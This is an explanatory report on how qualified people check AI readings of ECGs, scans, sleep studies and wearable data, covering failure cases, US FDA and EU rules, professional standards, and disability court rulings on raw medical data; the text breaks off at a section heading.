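# Expert checking of AI readings of raw clinical and sensor data

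## From sensor reading to decision

Artificial intelligence (AI) software now interprets heart tracings, medical scans, sleep recordings and data from wearable sensors, and language models write summaries of the results. Expert checking means a person qualified to interpret the underlying data reviews the software's output. In some settings, rules require this check before anyone acts on a reading. In others, the output goes straight to a patient or treating doctor, and it can be hard to find out afterwards whether an expert reviewed it.

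Raw data are sensor or test output that no qualified person has yet interpreted, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity), a scan or a stream of glucose values. An AI reading is a finding, measurement or diagnosis that software produces from raw data. An AI summary is text that software writes from records, reports or readings, and it may omit findings or invent them. Over-reading is when an expert checks an AI reading with the raw data open. A clinician signs off on a reading or summary by formally adopting it as their own, and can do so without opening the raw data.

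### One 24-hour heart recording

Suppose a patient with palpitations wears a Holter monitor, a small recorder wired to electrodes on the chest, for a day. Some information is lost at the electrodes, because each lead records a voltage between points on the body and shows the heart from only one direction. A standard hospital ECG has 12 leads. The recorders used by Fiorina, Maupain and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of an Ambulatory ECG Analysis Platform Using Deep Neural Networks*, had three, and most stick-on patches have one, from two electrodes close together. Steinberg, Varma and colleagues (2017), in *2017 ISHNE‐HRS expert consensus statement on ambulatory ECG and external cardiac monitoring/telemetry*, point out that a single lead cannot show where in the heart an abnormal rhythm starts. No later step can recover the missing views. The technician who fits the electrodes can still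 notice a misplaced one, and the patient may notice a loose one.

The body also picks up 50 or 60 Hz interference from power lines, which can swamp the heart's signal. The recorder cancels part of this, converts the voltage to numbers, and filters out slow drift from breathing and fast noise from muscle tremor. This filtering can also remove some of the heart's signal. Doctors look for signs that the heart muscle is short of blood in the ST segment, the stretch just after the tall spike of each beat. *High-Bandpass Filters in Electrocardiography* recounts that the American Heart Association warned in 1990 that a filter cutting off frequencies below 0.5 Hz may distort this segment, while one set at 0.05 Hz does not. *Reliable Detection of Myocardial Ischemia Using Machine Learning* treats 0.67 Hz as safe. Both may be right, because earlier research had traced the distortion to filters delaying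 some frequencies more than others, which depends on the filter's design as well as its setting. At the upper end, a 40 Hz cut-off clears the noise but raises the point where the ST segment begins, while a 150 Hz cut-off avoids that but leaves in a good deal of noise. A cardiologist who sees only the filtered trace may be unable to tell whether a shifted ST segment comes from the heart or from the filter. Knowing the filter setting could give them reason to suspect the filter, and comparing the trace with the unfiltered signal could confirm the cause.

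Software then searches the waveform for beats. According to *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), this task keeps the software under the agency's oversight. Fiorina and colleagues, three of whom were employees of the company Cardiologs, tested the company's platform. One neural network in the platform marks where each wave of each heartbeat starts and ends. Another labels every 10 seconds of the recording with one or more of six categories: normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation or flutter, other fast rhythms from the upper chambers, blocked conduction between the chambers, ventricular tachycardia (a fast and sometimes deadly rhythm from the lower chambers), and noise. A day of recording produces 8,640 sets of labels. These labels don't preserve the shape of the waves, and an abnormality outside the six categories gets no label at this step.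 If the software misses a beat, the heart can appear to pause, and if it counts noise as beats, the heart can appear to race. Anyone who compares the labels with the waveform can still see these mistakes.

The physician confirms or changes a list of proposed episodes, with the full signal also available. The report that follows contains selected strips of tracing and some totals. The result may reach the patient's record as a single line, such as "no atrial fibrillation on 24-hour monitor". (Atrial fibrillation is an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers that raises the risk of stroke.) A later doctor cannot tell from that line how many hours were unreadable or how many leads the recorder had. Under the protocol in *Design and rationale of the RISC-trial*, a trial of sending patients home after a faint, treating physicians do not routinely receive the full Holter report, only clinically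 relevant findings.

The doctor who prescribes based on that line can catch an error only if it doesn't fit the patient. Smulyan (2018), in *The Computerized ECG*, counts this clinical context as an advantage that trained physicians have over the computer. If nobody notices the error, the patient may get the wrong drug, an unnecessary catheter procedure or an implanted device. An error can also leave a dangerous rhythm untreated, which Steinberg and colleagues consider potentially the more serious mistake.

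### Why software chooses what the expert sees

A 24-hour recording from three leads sampled 200 times a second contains about 52 million values and, at 70 beats a minute, about 100,000 heartbeats. In the study by Fiorina and colleagues, cardiologists took a median of 4.4 minutes to analyse a recording on the AI platform, and heart-rhythm specialists took 6.0 minutes on conventional software. To look at every beat in 4.4 minutes, a person would have to view nearly 400 a second.

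Expert readers sometimes classify every beat themselves, on short strips. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI model with technicians on 211,010 days of recording from 14,606 patients. For a reference standard, 17 panels of three expert readers labelled every beat in 5,235 strips of 34 seconds each, about two days of recording in total.

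The technicians in that study had annotated the full recordings beat by beat as part of routine care, with software that compared beats by shape and could group them. They also reviewed each whole recording, verified every event the algorithm had detected, checked the stretches that patients had marked for symptoms, and inspected the fastest and slowest minutes. They then picked episodes for the physician's report. According to a team that included staff of the AI model's maker, the technicians still missed far more dangerous rhythms than the model did.

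When software lists the episodes for an expert to review, false alarms are much easier to correct than misses. The expert can open an episode wrongly labeled ventricular tachycardia and remove it from the list, but nothing directs them to a real episode that the software missed elsewhere in the day's recording.

### Arrangements for an expert check

Services differ in how much of the raw data they put in front of a person, and when.

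| Arrangement | What the expert looks at | What can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Expert reads first | The raw data, before any AI output | What the expert overlooks, unless someone then compares the AI reading |
| Expert reads after the AI | The AI reading, with the raw data open | Errors in stretches that the expert does not open, or opens and accepts |
| Review by exception | Only the cases or stretches that software flags | Every miss among the rest |
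| Sampled audit | A random share of cases, in full | Errors in all the other cases |
| Sign-off on a summary alone | The text | Any earlier error that leaves the text plausible |
| Autonomous reporting | Nothing in that case | Every error, until something else reveals it |

In practice these are combined, and the combination determines which errors can be found. In *Early and Late Postoperative Atrial Fibrillation After Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting*, one cardiologist analysed every recording and a second independently reviewed those with relevant arrhythmias (abnormal rhythms). The second cardiologist could dispute a false arrhythmia, and a senior heart-rhythm specialist then made the final decision. But the second cardiologist would not have seen any recording that the first had wrongly cleared. *Detection of unknown atrial fibrillation by prolonged ECG monitoring* describes a fuller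 check, in which cardiac physiologists at an English hospital trust analysed 584 seven-day recordings and two physicians reviewed every analysis. The physicians found no discrepancy over atrial fibrillation. The physiologists may have made no mistakes, or the physicians may have tended to accept the finished analyses they started from, and the result fits both explanations.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion or to miss what the machine did not flag. A cardiologist shows it by accepting the label "atrial fibrillation" on a noisy strip because the software put it there, or by looking no further once the software's list of episodes ends. It differs from the blind spot of review by exception because the biased reader has the evidence on the screen, while the reader of exceptions never receives it.

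Fiorina and colleagues backed up their comparison of AI-based and conventional analyses with a sampled audit. An expert settled the cases in which the two analyses disagreed, and one specialist fully verified a random 5% of the cases in which they agreed. This kind of audit can show how often errors occur, but it does little for a patient whose case is among the other 95%.

Johnson and colleagues go further and propose that AI alone read most of the signal, with physicians confirming the episodes it selects. They acknowledge that no health professional would then ever see large amounts of ECG data, so they argue that the software must be very good at ruling out dangerous rhythms. This amounts to review by exception for the selected episodes and autonomous reporting for the remaining hours.

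### Read by an expert, by software or by nobody

Any stretch of raw data has been read by an expert, only by software, or not at all. A signature on the report does not show which, because the person who signed may have opened only a few strips or none. Data in the last two groups are unexamined, meaning that no qualified person has looked at them. The difference between these groups still matters, because software that has read a recording may have detected something without reporting it.

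Software for Philips heart monitors identified episodes of atrial fibrillation, ventricular tachycardia and other abnormal rhythms between July 2022 and July 2024, but some never reached a technician, according to the FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*. Some of these events met the criteria for alerting the ordering doctor. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) traces the fault to a disabled analysis step and lists 41,282 customers. The agency knew of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the problem, though such reports do not establish that the fault caused each one. Philips offered to reprocess the old recordings, and each practice could choose whether this covered all, some or none of its affected patients.

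Some data from another monitor, iRhythm's Zio AT patch, reached no reader of any kind. If a patient's registration was incomplete, the system still collected the ECG, but it "cannot be read by anyone", according to the FDA's *iRhythm Technologies, Inc* (2023), a warning letter to the company. The FDA wrote that iRhythm had known of this since at least 2017, and FDA inspectors confirmed 39 examples. The patch also stopped transmitting after 100 events triggered by the patient or 500 detected automatically, and iRhythm did not warn patients of the limit or include a warning in the labelling for physicians. FDA inspectors recorded a complaint about a patient who lost consciousness during 32 minutes of ventricular tachycardia, which the service reported a week later. The company's investigation found that the device had reached its limit. iRhythm called the limit a design feature, not a defect.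 It has since obtained FDA clearance for updates to the device, as Medical Device Network's *iRhythm secures 510(k) clearance for Zio device updates after FDA warning* reports.

To the doctor waiting for results, all these failures looked like a heart with no abnormalities. "Nothing flagged" can mean that the software correctly found no abnormality in a good recording, but it can also mean that the sensor was off, the signal was noise, the transmission stopped, the software missed the episode, or the alert reached no one.

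How likely a person is to have a condition after a test result depends on the test's sensitivity and specificity, and also on how common the condition is. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test does not flag. Apple's *Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature Instructions for Use* reports that the company's watch notified 124 of the 140 wearers in whom a reference ECG patch found atrial fibrillation, a sensitivity of 88.6%. Of the 292 wearers without it, 290 got no notification, a specificity of 99.3%. So 306 people got no notification, and 16 of them, about 5%, had atrial fibrillation. Nearly a third of all these participants had the condition. In a group where it is rarer, a smaller share of the people who get no notification would have it, even if the watch were no more accurate.

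Apple also warns that the feature gathers data only while the wearer is still, that it does not monitor constantly, and that the absence of an alert does not rule out disease. Published sensitivities have a related weakness. Johnson and colleagues could count a rhythm as missed only if the AI model or the technicians had found it, so an episode that both overlooked counted against neither. Fiorina and colleagues had the same problem outside their 5% audit. Both teams acknowledge this limitation, and the true sensitivities in both studies may be lower than the published ones.

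### Faults in the recording itself

Software can read a signal correctly and still be wrong about the patient if something went wrong during the measurement. An expert can often see this in the raw data. If a technician swaps the two arm electrodes, one lead of the ECG comes out upside down, a pattern that trained readers recognise. Movement and loose electrodes produce deflections that look like atrial fibrillation or ventricular tachycardia, and poor contact can look like a pause in the heartbeat. Steinberg and colleagues reproduce recordings in which one channel seems to show a dangerous rhythm while the other shows normal beats continuing throughout. Most artefacts can be recognised this way when several channels are recorded side by side. A single-lead patch does not allow that comparison, and a doctor who receives only the words "ventricular tachycardia" has no trace to examine.

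Other faults leave no visible sign in the reading. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in the blood by shining two wavelengths of light through a finger. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five models on 903 intensive-care patients in England and compared 11,018 readings with arterial blood samples taken at the same time. Readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with darker skin than in those with lighter skin. A gap of this size can change decisions near a threshold for action. The health service's home-monitoring scheme told patients to seek help at 94% or below. When the blood sample showed 92% or less, the oximeter still read above 94% in 7.6 to 62.2% of measurements for darker skin, depending on the model, compared with 1.2 to 26.9% for lighter skin.

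A clinician who later reviews every stored value will find a plausible series of numbers. The clinician may suspect from the patient's skin tone that the readings are too high, but individual readings vary too widely for anyone to correct them by subtracting a fixed amount. Only a blood sample taken at the time would have revealed the error. The FDA's draft guidance, described by Undark (2025), therefore addresses manufacturers. It recommends a label for oximeters shown to be accurate across a range of skin tones, and proposes a public list of the models that have passed through such a review.

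## Which AI readings the rules require an expert to check

Most rules on medical software apply to the manufacturer, as the draft guidance on oximeters does. They set out what a company must show before selling a product and rarely require anyone to look at a particular patient's data. Where that duty exists, it tends to come from professional societies' standards, the conditions on a product's label or state laws on medical practice. Some of these require a clinician to see the raw data, while others require only that a clinician read and accept a text.

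### When software counts as a medical device

In the United States, software for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease is generally a medical device, and the FDA can require evidence from its maker before it goes on sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some software that advises health professionals. The FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in its guidance on clinical decision support, which it published on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but the statute is. Software escapes regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

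1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a test result, a diagnosis in the patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations, without replacing or directing the professional's judgment. Software that advises patients fails here.
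4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The ban on images, signals and patterns covers almost every AI reading of raw data. Software that measures a nodule on a CT scan, detects an arrhythmia in an ECG waveform or diagnoses sleep apnoea from breathing patterns is still a device, no matter how carefully a doctor reviews its output. Software that only turns the electrical signal from the electrodes into a waveform is also a device. An ordinary photograph counts as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose.

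The rules treat software differently when it starts from the words in a report. If a radiologist has written that a breast scan shows a "BIRADS category 4 lesion", meaning a suspicious one, the FDA treats that finding as medical information. Several examples in the guidance show that how the rules treat software depends heavily on its input and purpose.

| Subject | Can escape regulation | Remains a regulated device |
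|---|---|---|
| Radiology | Drafts a summary and a diagnostic recommendation from a radiologist's findings | Does the same, but also analyses the image to produce findings or measurements |
| Glucose | Lists next steps from laboratory glucose results and a diagnosis of prediabetes | Analyses readings from a continuous monitor every 30 minutes for signs of low blood sugar |
| Heart rhythm | Ranks treatments for atrial fibrillation diagnosed in a Holter report | Looks for an irregular rhythm in five successive intervals between heartbeats |
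| Heart disease | Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |

The radiology summary gives one specific recommendation, which the FDA still regards as more than supporting a decision. The agency says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. This policy, called enforcement discretion, is weaker than an exemption. The FDA also expects a health professional to review, revise and finalise the summary.

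In that example an expert has already interpreted the image. The criterion on medical information does not always ensure this, because the FDA also accepts the results of medical devices used according to their labelling. One of its examples is a statement that detection software placed twelve marks on a scan. A second program could therefore work from that output even if no radiologist had checked the marks. The guidance also does not specify whether a cardiologist must have over-read the Holter recording before software ranks treatments for the atrial fibrillation in the report. The FDA may have assumed so, since its example of an ECG report was annotated by a health professional.

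### One glucose result and a stream of them

The FDA classes a laboratory glucose result of 95 mg/dL as medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. It defines a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements, and says that routine vital signs taken at separate appointments generally do not count. It acknowledges a continuum between a single sample and continuous sampling, but does not say how many readings make a pattern.

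Its examples narrow the range somewhat. Hourly readings of pulse and blood oxygen are a pattern, as are several measurements of troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases) over 24 hours, but the average daily step count of a patient with chronic lung disease is not. The FDA classes software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily heart rate, oxygen and blood pressure readings as a device, but the reasons it gives are the software's specific output and urgent use, not the daily readings. The boundary therefore seems to lie between hourly and daily measurement, at least for vital signs.

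The distinction makes some practical sense for expert checking. A doctor can compare one glucose value with the patient's symptoms and repeat the test if they don't match. A monitor that takes a reading every five minutes produces 288 a day, and the doctor usually sees a graph or a few statistics that software derives from them. But the rule determines only whether the software needs FDA oversight, and does not require the doctor to look at the 288 values.

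### Why urgent uses fail the independent-review test

To let a professional review the basis for a recommendation, the FDA recommends that software or its labelling identify the intended users and patients, list the medical information the software uses, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated it. The output should also flag missing or corrupted patient data. Developers can use another approach if it achieves the same result.

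One program in the guidance suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the latest mammography report and other parts of the medical record. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but the doctor cannot tell which information it took from the record, which variables influenced its advice, or whether the developers kept the validation data separate from the training data. The FDA therefore classes it as a device, even though it never analyses the images.

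Better disclosure would not help with critical, time-sensitive decisions because, according to the FDA, a professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for the recommendation. The FDA also says that automation bias increases when action is urgent, because the user cannot adequately consider other information.

Software that works from an expert's reading of a scan can still be regulated as a device, as two examples involving suspected stroke show. In one, software uses a radiologist's score or report of a head CT to indicate whether to start a specific drug. In the other, it combines the radiologist's findings with information from admission to indicate whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre. Both programs remain devices because they give specific directions under time pressure.

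Even when there is enough time, "independent review" requires less than over-reading. A doctor reviewing the basis for the radiology summary would look at the radiologist's findings and the relevant guideline. Both could look sound even if the radiologist had missed a tumour. The criterion does not require anyone to open the scan, which would show the error.

### What changed from the 2022 guidance

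The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave a single, specific output instead of a list of options, or if it calculated a patient's risk of a specific disease. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, explain that the FDA removed both conditions and introduced enforcement discretion for some of these products. They find it unclear why the agency did not widen its interpretation of the statute instead. Developers get the same result for now, but the FDA can withdraw its discretion later.

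The other changes also favour developers. In 2022 the FDA counted as medical information only the kind that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients. It now also accepts other information if well-understood and accepted sources support its relevance to care. A summary of how the software works, at a level of detail that suits the user, can be enough for independent review, and the FDA warns against overloading users with information. This helps companies protect proprietary methods, but it could leave a doctor with less information for finding a mistake, depending on what the company omits.

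The FDA moved its discussion of automation bias from the criterion on supporting recommendations to the one on independent review. The correction of 29 January removed leftover references to time-critical decisions from the earlier passage. Some examples still describe urgent uses as failing both criteria, but this inconsistency makes little practical difference because a program that fails either one is still a device.

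Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment. They consider some of the agency's earlier oversight too conservative, but warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses may harm patients if nobody has properly validated the software. Under the changes they describe, software that analyses a scan or an ECG waveform still counts as a device. The changes mainly affect software that turns a reading or report into advice. More of this software can now reach clinicians without FDA review, which leaves more of the burden on whoever checks its output.

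### Device status and the check on an individual patient

Software may be regulated as a device whether or not a clinician checks its output. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images. Software that plans radiation therapy for a professional's review is also a device. When the FDA assesses a product, it can consider whether someone reviews the output.

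The maker of exempt software must intend for a professional to be able to review the basis for its recommendations, but the professional may still accept a recommendation without that review. The FDA's guidance covers the product's design and labelling, not what a doctor must do with each patient.

More specific instructions can appear in the indications for use, the part of a cleared product's labelling that describes who should use it and for what. They vary considerably:

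- EnsoSleep scores sleep recordings automatically. Its indications make all automatically scored events subject to verification by a qualified clinician. Verifying a pause in breathing means looking at the tracing, so this amounts to a demand for sight of the raw data, though only where the software has scored an event.
- Viz.ai's stroke-alert software notifies a specialist when it suspects a blocked artery in the brain and shows compressed images on a phone. The specialist is responsible for viewing the uncompressed images on a diagnostic screen before making decisions about care. This also demands sight of the raw data, again in the cases that the software flags.
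- The Cardiologs platform, which Fiorina and colleagues tested, offers its ECG interpretations as advice for a physician to weigh with the patient's history, symptoms and other information. Its indications say that the interpretation should not be the sole means of diagnosis. They call for a physician's judgment, but leave more room over how much of the recording to open.

These labels govern how the manufacturer may market the product. A doctor who ignores one does not automatically break the law, because US physicians can generally use devices in ways the label does not cover. A court may still consider the label when deciding whether the doctor was negligent.

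### The FDA's questions about generative AI

Generative AI makes it harder to separate reading, summarising and advising, because one program may do all three in a single conversation. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on the subject, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it doesn't change policy. The FDA is accepting comments until 19 October.

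The paper proposes to judge risk on two scales. One is how independently the software acts, and the other is how much harm could follow if someone relies on an incorrect output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives the four positions on the scale of independence:

1. Information without a direction, such as a risk score for a future cardiovascular event.
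2. Information that directs action, such as a strong recommendation to seek emergency care.
3. Action under a health professional's supervision.
4. Fully autonomous action.

The scale of possible harm can matter more than how independently the AI acts. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks as lower risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if a professional supervises both to the same extent. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) adds an example in which the software only gives patients information. Recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, but telling someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high risk.

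The proposal most relevant to raw data covers software that measures something or processes a signal. Crowell & Moring report that the FDA is considering whether to place such functions higher on the scale of harm because users often cannot verify the result. A doctor may be unable to check the calculation behind a sensor's number, but can at least compare a treatment recommendation with a guideline. The agency also asks whether functions for patients or generalists carry more risk than those for specialists, who may be better at recognising a wrong answer.

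The FDA's view of software that adds "talk to your doctor" to its advice is less clear. Crowell & Moring say the agency is considering whether the phrase makes an output less directive. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA notes that the disclaimer "may not" have that effect. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, says that it does not. The law firms' more cautious wording better fits the FDA's paper, which asks for comments and sets no policy. A patient told to change an insulin dose could well do so before the next appointment, and the disclaimer does not ensure that the doctor sees the glucose readings.

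A program may begin a conversation with general information and gradually become more directive, so the FDA is considering how to assess realistic conversations instead of single answers. The agency also counts sending too many people for care as a possible harm. A program that refers everyone to a doctor would miss few emergencies, but it would increase anxiety and use up appointments, and patients might eventually stop trusting its warnings.

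The discussion paper partly overlaps with the decision-support guidance. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) cites the FDA's remark that asking whether users know enough to evaluate an output seems consistent with the independent-review criterion. The firm cautions that the two frameworks do not match exactly and that the existing decision-support policy still applies.

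The paper also discusses having independent clinicians periodically check a sample of real inputs and outputs after a product goes on sale, while the manufacturer repeats its tests and monitors for declining performance. In return, the FDA might accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks before authorising the product. Innolitics, which has a commercial interest in the outcome, favours this exchange because a study before launch tests one version of the software on one population, whereas monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Any delay in finding a fault could harm patients outside the sample. The FDA also asks whether other software could do some of the monitoring, though that software would need evaluation too.

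According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA does not explain which generative functions are devices, what evidence it would expect at each level of risk, or how its two scales relate to the three existing classes of medical device. The firm notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the main guidance followed years later.

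There are few, if any, regulated generative AI products to learn from so far. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, but Innolitics cites UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as having a narrow language-model function under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational program around a fixed protocol, so the two sources may disagree partly about what counts as using generative AI in the regulated function.

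### Wearables sold for wellness

The FDA also revised its policy on low-risk wellness products on 6 January 2026. It had told the company WHOOP, in a warning letter, that a wearable's blood pressure estimate was inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so WHOOP could not avoid device regulation by describing the feature as wellness. The FDA largely abandoned that position in the revised policy.

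A non-invasive wearable that estimates blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood glucose can now count as a wellness product if it meets the conditions quoted by Gonzalez and Newberger. The maker must not intend it for diagnosis or treatment, or as a substitute for an authorised device. The technology must be safe without specific regulatory controls, and its outputs must not prompt specific clinical action. Values that resemble clinical ones need validation, and the FDA mentions the manufacturer's own testing as one option. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) gives the example of a wearable that estimates glucose to show users the effects of their diet, which qualifies only if the maker specifically warns against its use by people with diabetes.

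No expert has to look at the readings from such a product. The wearable may tell the user that an evaluation by a health professional could be helpful, but it must not call the reading abnormal or include clinical thresholds. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse consumers, because the message would recommend seeking medical advice without explaining why. They also find the policy inconsistent on whether a product may use validated clinical values.

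The same kind of measurement can therefore fall under different rules depending on its purpose. Software that searches a glucose stream for dangerous lows and notifies a doctor is a medical device. A wearable that estimates glucose for someone interested in nutrition may be a wellness product. If its user brings the numbers to a doctor, the doctor would have to decide how much to trust data the FDA has not reviewed.

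### Human oversight in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a general duty of human oversight. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override the output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, a hospital that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

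The measures these provisions require depend on the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting, and a doctor does not have to open the scan or tracing in every case. Over-reading every case could satisfy the article, and review by exception might too if the risk were low enough. The legislators wrote a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must generally verify a match before anyone acts on it, but they included no equivalent for medical readings.

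AI in a medical device counts as high-risk under the act if the device needs an assessment by an outside body. The high-risk duties for such products were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For high-risk uses that the act lists separately, outside product law, the duties apply from 2 December 2027.

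Until then, the main European rules for these products are in the Medical Device Regulation. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions generally falls into at least class IIa, the lower of two medium-risk classes. If a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, the software belongs in class III, the highest. An outside organisation called a notified body assesses products in all these classes before they receive the CE mark that allows their sale.

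The regulation does not generally require a clinician to check each output. The manufacturer's stated intended purpose and instructions for use can require a clinician to confirm the reading, or they can describe a product that works alone. Some CE-marked software already reports certain scans without a human reader.

### Duties on the clinician

Professional societies have set more direct requirements, some of them long before current AI systems existed. In 2007 the American Heart Association, the American College of Cardiology and the Heart Rhythm Society published joint recommendations on standardising the ECG. The societies described computer interpretation as an aid to the expert reader and required a physician to over-read every computer-based report. To do this, the physician has to look at the raw tracing and compare the computer's statements with it.

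The requirement is practical for a standard ECG, which lasts about ten seconds and fits on one page. It is much harder to follow literally for a day of monitoring, where the cardiologist may confirm only selected strips.

The American Academy of Sleep Medicine took a similar position on home tests for sleep apnoea in 2017. A physician who is board-certified in sleep medicine, or overseen by someone who is, must review and interpret the raw data. Signing off on an automatic count of breathing pauses is therefore not enough. The rule makes sense because patients set up the test themselves, and a loose sensor can produce a plausible but wrong count that a physician could detect only by checking the raw data.

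In 1997, the American Academy of Neurology and the American Clinical Neurophysiology Society said that only physicians highly skilled in reading ordinary electroencephalograms (EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity) should use quantitative EEG, which converts the waveforms into numbers or coloured maps. These physicians were to use it alongside the conventional reading, so the standard requires them to look at the raw recording. The standard predates today's neural networks, but the reason for it still applies to them. Eye movements and muscle activity can distort the calculated result, and a skilled reader can often recognise them in the waveform.

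State laws tend to focus on the document that AI produces. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a clinic, hospital or medical practice uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. The message must carry a notice that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human health professional, unless a licensed or certified provider reads and reviews it first. Providers can therefore choose between a disclaimer and a review, and the reviewer only has to read the text, not check the raw data or sign off. A separate California law, SB 1120, restricts the use of AI in health insurers' decisions about medical necessity.

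Texas goes further with SB 1188, in force since September 2025. It allows health care practitioners to use AI for diagnosis only within the scope of their licence and where no other law prohibits it. They must tell patients about the AI and review all records created with it in a manner consistent with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. The statute does not expressly require them to review the scan or waveform behind a record. A Texas doctor who carefully reads an AI-written ECG report without opening the tracing might therefore comply with SB 1188 but fall short of what the cardiology societies have required since 2007.

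## Medical data that no expert has read, in benefit, insurance and court decisions

Judges and insurers also make decisions from medical data. In the United States, the law on what a layperson may conclude from such data is most developed for disability benefits, which the Social Security Administration (SSA) pays to people whose health prevents them from working. A rejected claimant can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for the agency and usually has no medical training. The judge must decide the claimant's "residual functional capacity", which is what they can still do despite their illness, such as how much they can lift and how long they can stand. Federal courts uphold the judge's finding if substantial evidence supports it, but several have held that a judge generally cannot derive the finding from "raw medical data" alone.

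### What the courts mean by raw medical data

Courts use "raw medical data" to mean more than unread scans and tracings. In *Rivera v. Social Security*, doctors had reported on a claimant's carpal tunnel syndrome without relating it to work tasks such as handling objects. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for Puerto Rico and most of New England, held that this left the judge with only raw medical data. The court used "raw" more broadly than a doctor would, because it was asking whether anyone qualified had said what the diagnosis meant for the person's ability to work.

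Courts often cite *Manso-Pizarro v. Secretary of Health and Human Services*, which the First Circuit decided in 1996. Victoria Manso-Pizarro had worked for 22 years as a kitchen helper in a school cafeteria, where she stood or walked for six hours a day and lifted up to 30 pounds. During twelve days in hospital in 1991, tests showed episodes of ventricular tachycardia, seven ECGs showed a fast heart rate and two chest X-rays showed an enlarged heart. Doctors had made these diagnoses, but much of their handwriting was illegible, and none of them had assessed what she could still do. The administrative law judge found no restriction on standing or lifting in the record and concluded that she could return to her job.

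The appeals court sent the case back for expert evidence, because her conditions did not look so mild that a layperson could tell they didn't affect her work. The judge had treated the lack of a written restriction as evidence that she could work.

In the First Circuit case *Nguyen v. Chater* (1999), the judge had a medical opinion and rejected it. Hung Nguyen, a welder and carpenter, had injured his back. A radiologist and a neurologist read his MRI scans and disagreed about the size of a herniated disc in May 1993, but a later scan showed marked narrowing of the spinal canal, which the neurologist thought could explain the severe pain. The neurologist repeatedly wrote that Nguyen was incapacitated. The judge considered this exaggerated and found that Nguyen could do a full range of sedentary work if he changed position during scheduled breaks.

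No doctor had said so, and the medical adviser had never addressed the later scans. The First Circuit held that the judge could not interpret the data in functional terms himself or replace an uncontradicted medical opinion with his own. The SSA has since stopped giving special weight to a treating doctor's opinion in claims filed from March 2017 onward, which probably weakens the second ground more than the first.

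The Seventh Circuit's *Rebecca Akin v. Nancy Berryhill* (2018) concerned scans that arrived after two of the agency's doctors had reviewed Akin's file, in August 2012 and March 2013. Both thought she could do sedentary work. In March 2014, an MRI showed moderate to severe narrowing of the spinal canal in her back and a worsening disc herniation in her neck that pressed on the spinal cord. The judge hearing her claim still relied on the two doctors. He decided for himself that the scans were consistent with her impairments but did not support her claim of disabling pain.

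The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held that he was not qualified to do this without an expert opinion. It accepted that the scans might support him, and noted that he could have asked for an updated medical opinion. The MRI findings it quotes were already in words, but the case lacked an expert who could connect Akin's narrowed canal with her pain and capacity to work.

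The Chicago Daily Law Bulletin (2019) reports that the same court also sent back Shannon McHenry's case because a judge had compared a recent MRI report with older records without a medical expert's help. The ABA Journal's *Posner opinion takes aim at denial of disability benefits* describes another case, in which neither of two reviewing doctors had received the claimant's MRI. Judge Richard Posner criticised the administrative law judge for "playing doctor" with it. He also found it odd to ask anaesthesiologists about spinal-cord problems, so a medical licence may not be enough if the doctor works in the wrong field.

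### When a judge may decide without a doctor

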